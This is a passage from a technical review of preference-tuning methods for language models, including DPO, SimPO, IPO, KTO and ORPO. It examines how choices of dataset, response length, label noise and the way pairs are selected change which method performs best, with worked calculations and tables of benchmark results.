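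The 9% understates the effect of the data because each win rate is measured against an SFT model for the same task, which removes most of the difference between the datasets. The other two figures are more useful because they imply that a method's advantage depended considerably on the data, which the comparison of DPO with PPO gave no reason to expect. Some of that 26% is noise, though, since each win rate comes from only 200 prompts.

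### The order of the datasets on eight models

*When Data is the Algorithm* tests whether the best dataset for one model is also the best for another. It uses five datasets, eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and 14 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction-following, mathematics and coding. The only training algorithm it uses is length-normalised DPO, so it can't compare the effect of data with the effect of the algorithm.

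The five datasets differ greatly in size:

- TuluDPO, the preference mixture for Tülu 3 8B, has 272,898 pairs.
- UltraFeedback has about 60,000.
- Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected programs contain deliberately inserted bugs, has about 55,000.
- The ORPO mix, a collection named after the training method, has 44,218.
- HelpSteer2, with ratings by people, has about 10,700 prompts.

These are the average scores. UltraMix is a sixth dataset that the team made by selecting pairs from the other five.

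| Model | Before DPO | TuluDPO | ORPO mix or UltraFeedback, higher score | ORPO mix or UltraFeedback, lower score | HelpSteer2 | Code pairs | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.9 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 49.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 50.0 |
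| SmolLM3 3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
| Instella 3B | 43.5 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 35.1 | 34.1 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 36.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 38.7 |

The table combines the ORPO mix and UltraFeedback because the published figures conflict. The ORPO mix scores slightly higher on Llama and Qwen. For the other six models, the two datasets' scores are swapped between the summary table and the detailed tables, so UltraFeedback leads on five of the six in the summary table, while the ORPO mix leads on five of the six in the detailed tables.

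TuluDPO beats the other four original datasets on every model, by 0.2 to 1.9 points over the runner-up. The order of the other four varies by model. For example, HelpSteer2 beats the code pairs on five models and loses to them on three. The rank correlation of the five datasets between Llama and SmolLM3 is 0.4 if the summary table is right and 0.7 if the detailed tables are. In many of the earlier comparisons, the order of the algorithms is also stable only at the top.

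TuluDPO's size may explain much of its lead. Most models made one pass through each dataset in batches of 128 pairs, which gives about 2,100 updates on TuluDPO and about 83 on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 could score poorly because the model barely changed. The training settings for Llama and Qwen could also favor TuluDPO, since Lambert and colleagues developed them for that dataset.

The best dataset also depends on the skill being tested. On Llama, the code pairs gave the highest score on HumanEval, a coding test, at 70.7 compared with 67.2 for TuluDPO. But they lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. The ORPO mix was best on GSM8K, a math test, for both Llama and Qwen, and 29% of its prompts are mathematical, the highest share of any dataset compared.

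### Better pairs from the same sources

UltraMix beats TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, with 30% fewer pairs. About 81% of UltraMix's pairs come from TuluDPO, so most of the gain must come from leaving pairs out and adding a small number from elsewhere. *When Data is the Algorithm* built UltraMix by using models to rate each prompt's quality and each response, then keeping clear prompts whose chosen response had the higher rating.

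Some of this gain may not carry over to other tests. The first version of UltraMix did poorly on coding and instruction-following, so the team added more pairs of the kinds that seemed to be missing, then evaluated the final version on the same benchmarks. The first version beat TuluDPO on only six of the eight models, by at most 0.9 points.

Removing pairs with doubtful labels also helps. A separate reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70 to 80% of the pairs in TuluDPO, the ORPO mix, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Dropping the pairs where it disagreed raised the average score for all five datasets by 0.5 to 1.5 points on both Llama and Qwen, but did not change the order of the datasets on either model. These gains are similar in size to PPO's leads over DPO in the Tülu 2.5 study, although the two studies use different benchmarks.

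Researchers disagree on which property of the pairs matters most. Ivison and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's responses into three groups by the strength of the model that wrote them, with GPT-4 in the strongest group and Alpaca-7B in the weakest. They then trained with DPO on 10,000 pairs from each group. The average scores were 57.3 for the strong group, 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weak group. They conclude that judging correctly which response is better matters more than the quality of the responses.

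*AIR* (2025) reports the opposite. It compares pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 with pairs whose chosen response scored at most 6, keeping the gap between chosen and rejected responses similar. DPO training on the high-scoring pairs gave results 9.35 points better overall and 17.1 points better on Arena-Hard. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also concludes that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on that of the rejected ones.

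Differences in study design may explain the conflict. Ivison and colleagues sorted responses by model, and a weak model sometimes writes a good answer. They always used the highest-scoring response in the group as the chosen one, so their weak-model pairs probably contain better chosen responses than the group's average suggests. *AIR* sorted the individual responses instead, which separates good from bad more sharply. In addition, *AIR*'s largest gains are on chat benchmarks, which have a small weight in the Tülu 2.5 average.

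The source of the prompts makes a somewhat larger difference in UltraFeedback, though the subsets differ in size. Training on prompts from a single source gave average scores from 56.7 to 58.9, compared with 61.0 for the full dataset. Of the single sources, Flan, a collection of language tasks, gave the highest truthfulness score, and ShareGPT, a set of user conversations, gave the highest instruction-following score. Training on the 811 prompts from TruthfulQA slightly lowered truthfulness, so overlap with the test questions is unlikely to explain UltraFeedback's high truthfulness scores.

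*ActiveUltraFeedback* isolates the choice of pairs better. It keeps UltraFeedback's prompts and the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, draws responses from 30 models, and changes only the rule for picking the two responses to compare. These are the gains from DPO in percentage points. The average covers GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* treats differences below 0.8 points as noise.

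| Rule for choosing the pair | Average gain | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen: a large and a small Qwen 3 model | 13.7 | 31.6 |
| DRTS: one response likely to be good, one likely to be bad | 12.7 | 25.9 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 28.1 |
| MaxMin: the best and the worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 28.9 |
| Random pair | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| UltraFeedback's original pairs | 3.7 | 3.0 |
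| DTS: two responses likely to be good | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The four best rules all produce a wide gap in quality within each pair. DTS finds good responses but pairs them with each other, and it does worse than choosing at random. At least for DPO, then, a high-quality chosen response needs to be paired with a clearly worse one. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

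In these results, changing the pairs moved DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 by almost 30 points. On the same benchmark, when Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct, the best and worst of DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO differed by 16 to 20 points, depending on the labels, and SimPO led DPO by 4 to 6. The starting models differ, and some of the rules for choosing pairs were designed for other purposes, but even switching from random pairs to DRTS raised DPO's score by 18 points, several times SimPO's lead.

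This is the best evidence that data can matter more than the choice between DPO variants, and it doesn't depend on comparing a chat benchmark with a broad average. The two choices also can't be made separately, because DeltaQwen's pairs work much better with DPO than with IPO or SimPO. A developer who picked the dataset using DPO and then switched to SimPO could lose much of the gain.

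## Why would a dataset change which method wins?

Datasets differ in response length, label reliability, where the responses come from and how difficult the pairs are, and the losses react differently to each. The explanation based on length has the best experimental support, though some results conflict. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested an explanation based on difficulty, mainly on a toy problem. The explanations based on label noise and response source are largely conjecture, because none of the ranking studies changed only one of those two features and then retrained the methods.

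### Length

Take a pair with a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100. The model in training gives them average log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.1 per token, so their totals are −200 and −110. The reference model's totals are −202 and −109. DPO compares the two log-ratios:

$$\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) = [-200 + 202] - [-110 + 109] = 2 - (-1) = 3$$

SimPO compares the averages per token, so its gap is 0.1.

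If the chosen response doubles in length to 400 tokens and its gain over the reference model stays at 0.01 per token, its log-ratio rises from 2 to 4 and DPO's gap rises from 3 to 5. SimPO's gap stays at 0.1, and length-normalised DPO's gap stays at 0.02.

Extra tokens therefore lower DPO's loss even when the model favours each token no more than before. With a beta of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.55 to 0.47. The wider gap also reduces the pair's weight in the update from 0.43 to 0.38, but the chosen response now contributes twice as many tokens. If those tokens have similar gradients, the chosen response's total influence grows by about 77%.

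Lu and colleagues looked for this effect in real data by tracking DPO's gap during training on two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They report that DPO overestimates the gap when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when it is shorter. This is direct evidence that length distorts DPO's training signal, although the two subsets may differ in other ways. It doesn't show which method would win on each subset.

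Meng and colleagues came closer to testing that. They removed the two distinctive parts of SimPO one at a time, then added each of them to DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Version | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
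| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

SimPO depends heavily on length normalisation. Without it, the loss would compare the chosen response's total of −200 in the example with the rejected response's −110, and treat the pair as badly misordered even though the chosen response has the higher average. Training would then have to inflate the probability of long responses. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO without normalisation produced long, repetitive text. This version also learned little from pairs with a shorter chosen response, probably because the shorter response usually has the higher total already.

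Length affects DPO less because the reference model's total log-probabilities also fall as responses get longer. In the example, the reference gap is −93, so subtracting it cancels almost all of the −90 gap. But some of the effect remains. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation.

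Length normalisation raised DPO's score by 5.9 points on Mistral-Base, almost to SimPO's level, but lowered it by 5.1 on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to length bias in the data, which is strong in the Mistral-Base pairs, whereas the chosen and rejected responses in the Mistral-Instruct pairs are about equally long. If they are right, a dataset's length bias, which can be measured, determines whether DPO or length-normalised DPO wins. The two settings also use different starting models, though, so the explanation needs a test with the same starting model.

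A result in *RainbowPO* complicates this explanation. On pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written, length normalisation raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3%. The raw win rate barely changed, from 42.3% to 42.4%, while the responses became 10% shorter. This may not contradict Meng and colleagues, since a reward model can favour longer responses even when one model wrote all of them.

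### Certain, noisy and unbalanced labels

Azar and colleagues designed IPO for preferences that look certain. Suppose that the chosen response would win a share $p$ of many votes. The gap that minimises each loss is then

$$\text{DPO: } \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{IPO: } \frac{2p-1}{2\tau}$$

With both settings at 0.1, this gives:

| Share of votes for the chosen response | Best gap for DPO | Best gap for IPO |
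|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

Raising the probability that one response is preferred over another from 99% to 100% hardly changes IPO's target gap between the two, but removes any limit on DPO's. IPO's advantage should therefore be greatest on data with near-certain labels, such as math solutions that a program has checked.

The mathematics results don't support this. DPO scored slightly higher than IPO at both model sizes in the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, and the other comparisons give mixed results. One likely reason is that training stops long before DPO's gap becomes extreme, because pairs the model has already learned get little weight. In *RainbowPO*, replacing DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points with GPT-4 as the judge and raised it by 0.4 points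 with Llama 3 70B as the judge. That test used only one dataset, so it can't show whether label certainty matters.

Wrong labels should affect the methods differently. Imagine that the label on a pair is wrong and the model strongly favours the response marked as rejected, which gives a gap of −50. With the same settings as before:

- DPO's weight on the pair is 0.99, about twice its starting value of 0.5.
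- IPO's pull grows with the distance from its target. That distance is now 55 instead of 5, so the pull is eleven times as strong as at the start.
- If KTO's score for the response marked desirable is 50 below the reference point, that response's weight is 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the reference point.

By this reasoning, mislabelled data should favour KTO over DPO, and DPO over IPO. KTO's drawback is that it also gives very little weight to correct labels on hard examples.

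KTO can also handle unbalanced labels. A developer with 1,000 approved responses and 9,000 disapproved ones can weight each approved response nine times as heavily, so that the two groups count equally. DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO would need to match the responses into pairs first. This advantage can't appear in most of the comparisons covered here, because splitting preference pairs always produces equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples.

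To test the prediction about noise, researchers would need to reverse a known share of labels and retrain every method. The limited evidence so far doesn't favour KTO. UltraFeedback's labels appear to be noisy, yet KTO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in both settings where Meng and colleagues used those labels.

### Responses from other models

UltraFeedback's chosen responses often come from stronger models, and the model being trained may assign them low probability. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to a reference model, so training can make the chosen response even less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. An SFT term like ORPO's counteracts this and also trains the model to write things it wouldn't have written before. When the model wrote the chosen response itself, it has much less to learn from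 imitating it. ORPO should therefore do better relative to DPO when the chosen responses come from other models.

The results on AlpacaEval 2 fit this expectation. In Meng and colleagues' Base settings, which use responses from other models, ORPO trailed DPO by 0.4 points on Mistral and 6.0 on Llama. In their Instruct settings, which use the model's own responses, the gap widened to 2.3 points on Mistral and 11.8 on Llama. On Arena-Hard, however, ORPO went from 3.4 points behind DPO on Mistral-Base to 4.5 ahead on Mistral-Instruct, the opposite of the expected change.

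A more direct test is to add an SFT term to other loss functions. This lowered SimPO's chat score by 12 points in the experiment by Meng and colleagues, and lowered the score of length-normalised DPO from 44.3 to 39.9 in *RainbowPO*. Both experiments used the model's own responses, so the lower scores fit the argument.

But Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO's SFT term also hurt performance on UltraFeedback's original responses. Their model had already gone through SFT on the same chosen responses, so the term could add little. The SFT term may therefore help with responses from other models only when there is no separate SFT stage.

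The source of the responses can't explain every difference in how much an SFT term helps. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, DPO with an SFT term did far better on HH-RLHF than on TL;DR, although people or models other than the one being trained had written the responses in both datasets.

SimPO's lack of a reference model could matter for a related reason. DPO subtracts the reference model's gap from the trained model's gap, so each pair has its own offset, such as the −93 in the length example. SimPO replaces these offsets with one fixed margin. *RainbowPO* shows that this is mathematically the same as using an imaginary reference model whose average log-probability per token is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one by the same amount in every pair.

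If one model wrote both responses, the real reference model probably gives them similar average log-probabilities per token, and a fixed margin loses little information. If GPT-4 wrote one response and Alpaca-7B the other, the averages could differ widely, and SimPO should lose more by dropping the reference model. The results don't show this, since SimPO's average lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was about 5 points in both the Base and the Instruct settings. Mixing the real reference model with the imaginary one may work better than using either alone. *RainbowPO* raised the score of length-normalised DPO from 44.3 to 47.5 this way.

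The quality of the reference model may also matter. Meng and colleagues suspect that keeping a model close to a weak reference is unhelpful. Yet DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did best when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained with very little SFT data, which leaves the reference weak. Using a reference model can't be the only reason they did well, since ASFT doesn't use one and also beat SimPO and ORPO in some of those runs.

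Meng and colleagues also say that SimPO stays close to its starting model partly because its training data is diverse. A narrow dataset might therefore be riskier for SimPO than for DPO. SimPO gave very short answers after training on HH-RLHF, which could be an example of this risk. But on the narrow TL;DR task, SimPO did as well as DPO once Gorbatovski and colleagues had tuned both.

The AlpacaEval 2 rankings give little sign that the source of the responses changes the order of the methods. The five methods finish in the same order on Llama-3-Base and Llama-3-Instruct, and the two Mistral rankings differ only in a tie between KTO and ORPO. On Arena-Hard, the two Llama rankings have a correlation of 0.9, but the two Mistral rankings have a correlation of only 0.2. In all these comparisons, the starting model and the labeller change along with the responses. A clean test would change only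 the source of the responses and keep the prompts, starting model and labeller fixed.

### What the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning suggests

Research on the gap between DPO and PPO offers indirect evidence about on-policy data, because only PPO learns from fresh responses. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from how strongly DPO's loss reacts to a small change in each response's probability:

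$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}$$

If the chosen response is four times as probable as the rejected one, DPO's loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected response as to the chosen one. Ma and colleagues argue that DPO therefore concentrates on making bad responses less probable, which makes it vulnerable to data unlike the model's own output.

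They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible responses arranged along a line. The model's usual responses clustered around one point and the best responses around another. When the simulation drew pairs evenly from all 100 responses, DPO's strongest updates could fall far from both clusters, while a PPO-like method's did not. When it drew pairs from the model's own distribution, the two methods' updates were similar.

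The simulation supports the idea that off-policy data can widen the gap between methods, but it used no language model and tested none of the four DPO variants. The imbalance also depends on the units, because DPO's sensitivities to the two responses are equal and opposite when measured in log-probabilities, which the loss formula uses.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared DPO with the two-stage approach of reward modelling and reinforcement learning. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect training. The outcome then depends on what each network is able to represent:

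- If the reward model can represent the true preferences and the language model can represent the ideal behaviour, the two approaches reach the same result.
- If only the language model is too limited, the two-stage approach does at least as well as DPO. Collecting fresh pairs for DPO doesn't always close the gap.
- If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well.
- If both are limited in the same way, the approaches tie, and DPO with fresh pairs can beat both.

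On-policy data is therefore not a universal remedy, even in theory. Its value depends on why the model falls short.

DPO and reinforcement learning also differ when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ determine the preference. With $n$ pairs, DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a suitable reward model can reach an error of about $k\log d/n$. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 10,000 pairs, these errors are 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constants. Reinforcement learning should therefore have its largest advantage on small datasets whose preferences depend on a few simple qualities.

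On real data, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by the same margin on Chatbot Arena as on UltraFeedback, which has three times as many pairs, so dataset size doesn't predict their results. The theory also gives no ranking of the DPO variants, because none of them trains a separate reward model.

### Difficulty and prompt bias

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski et al.) offers an explanation for the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods. A model may give high scores to every response to one prompt and low scores to every response to another prompt. The paper calls a prompt's average score its bias.

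Suppose that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt score 3 and 2. Subtracting 2.5 from both gives 0.5 and −0.5, which leaves the order and the gap unchanged. A pairwise logistic loss is 0.31 before and after. ASFT's pointwise loss is

$$-\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l)$$

and it falls from 2.18 to 0.95. Pointwise training therefore pushes the model towards a shift that does nothing for the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove the general version: a uniform shift in a prompt's scores never changes a pairwise loss, but it usually changes a pointwise one.

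They propose that removing this bias takes capacity that the model could otherwise use on difficult pairs. The model has enough capacity for both on an easy task but too little to do either well on a very hard one, so the two kinds of loss should differ only at intermediate difficulty.

To test this, they trained very small neural networks, with one to eight hidden units, on artificial data. Each of the 2,000 examples had a prompt, represented by a number, and two responses of different quality. In one version, half of the prompts added a bonus of 0.9 to both responses. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

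Without the bonus, every loss reached the same accuracy. With it, pointwise losses removed more of the bias, as the theory predicts. With one hidden unit, the accuracies overlapped. With three, pairwise losses led clearly, and with more than four, all the losses converged. These results are good evidence that the mechanism can occur.

The evidence from language models is more limited. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1 8B, the models trained with pairwise losses kept more prompt bias and scored higher. With Llama 3.2 3B, bias measurements were mixed on both UltraFeedback and TL;DR, and performance differed little. That fits the theory if UltraFeedback is hard for the 3B model and TL;DR is easy.

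However, Gorbatovski and colleagues judged task difficulty after seeing the results. In mathematics, pairwise methods had a clearer lead at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion, which fits the theory if the task was too hard for the smaller model. If the lead had been clearer at 7 billion, they could have explained that too, by calling the task easy for the larger model. A stronger test would be to measure difficulty in advance, for example by the share of pairs that the starting model already orders correctly, and then predict where the gap should appear.

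Even if the theory is right, it can't explain why DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (without its SFT term) change order between datasets. All four are pairwise, so prompt bias doesn't directly affect them. In the toy experiment, DPO, SimPO and ORPO become the same loss.

### Objectives that are equivalent on paper

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, describes an algorithm that checks whether two losses have the same underlying objective. It breaks each loss into a score for each response, a weight for each pair and a function that turns the score gap into a loss. A loss can be reduced to a standard form if it meets three conditions:

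- The gap is a difference between two individual scores.
- The weight depends only on the prompt and not on the particular pair.
- The final function always moves in one direction as the gap grows.

Twenty-five of the 33 methods reduce to 14 standard forms. Ten share DPO's form, SimPO and ORPO share another, and IPO has a third. KTO can't be reduced because an example's weight depends on where its response falls relative to the reference point.

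SimPO's and ORPO's scores put any two responses in the same order, because the response with the higher average log-probability always has the higher odds too. In the length example, the averages are −1.0 and −1.1, so SimPO's gap is 0.10. Those averages correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.37 and 0.33, so ORPO's gap in log-odds is 0.15.

This equivalence leaves out parts of the methods that matter in practice. Gaikwad compares ORPO's odds without its SFT term and SimPO's score without its margin. Meng and colleagues included both parts, and SimPO clearly beat ORPO on AlpacaEval 2. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues removed ORPO's SFT term and tuned both methods, the two were almost level.

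Gaikwad also lists IPO as meeting the third condition, even though its squared loss falls until the gap reaches the target and then rises again. The classification treats DPO and IPO inconsistently. They use the same score, so they would be equivalent if only the order of responses counted, but the algorithm separates them because their final functions differ.

Equivalent objectives can still give different results in training, because the equivalence concerns the ideal solution with unlimited data, while real training takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Gaikwad notes that the size of the updates, the speed of convergence and the sensitivity to outliers can vary within a class. One of the ten methods in DPO's class is rDPO, which was designed for noisy labels.

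SimPO and ORPO show how the data could then matter. According to *RainbowPO*, ORPO's preference term behaves approximately like a SimPO loss without a margin, with a beta of $1/(1-p_\theta(y_l|x))$. This beta is 1.5 when the rejected response has a typical token probability of 0.33, and 5 when that probability is 0.8. ORPO's beta therefore rises as the rejected response becomes more predictable, while SimPO's stays fixed. Mathematics solutions and a model's own responses are usually more predictable than text by other writers, so the two losses could train similarly on one dataset and differently on another. None of the ranking studies has tested this.
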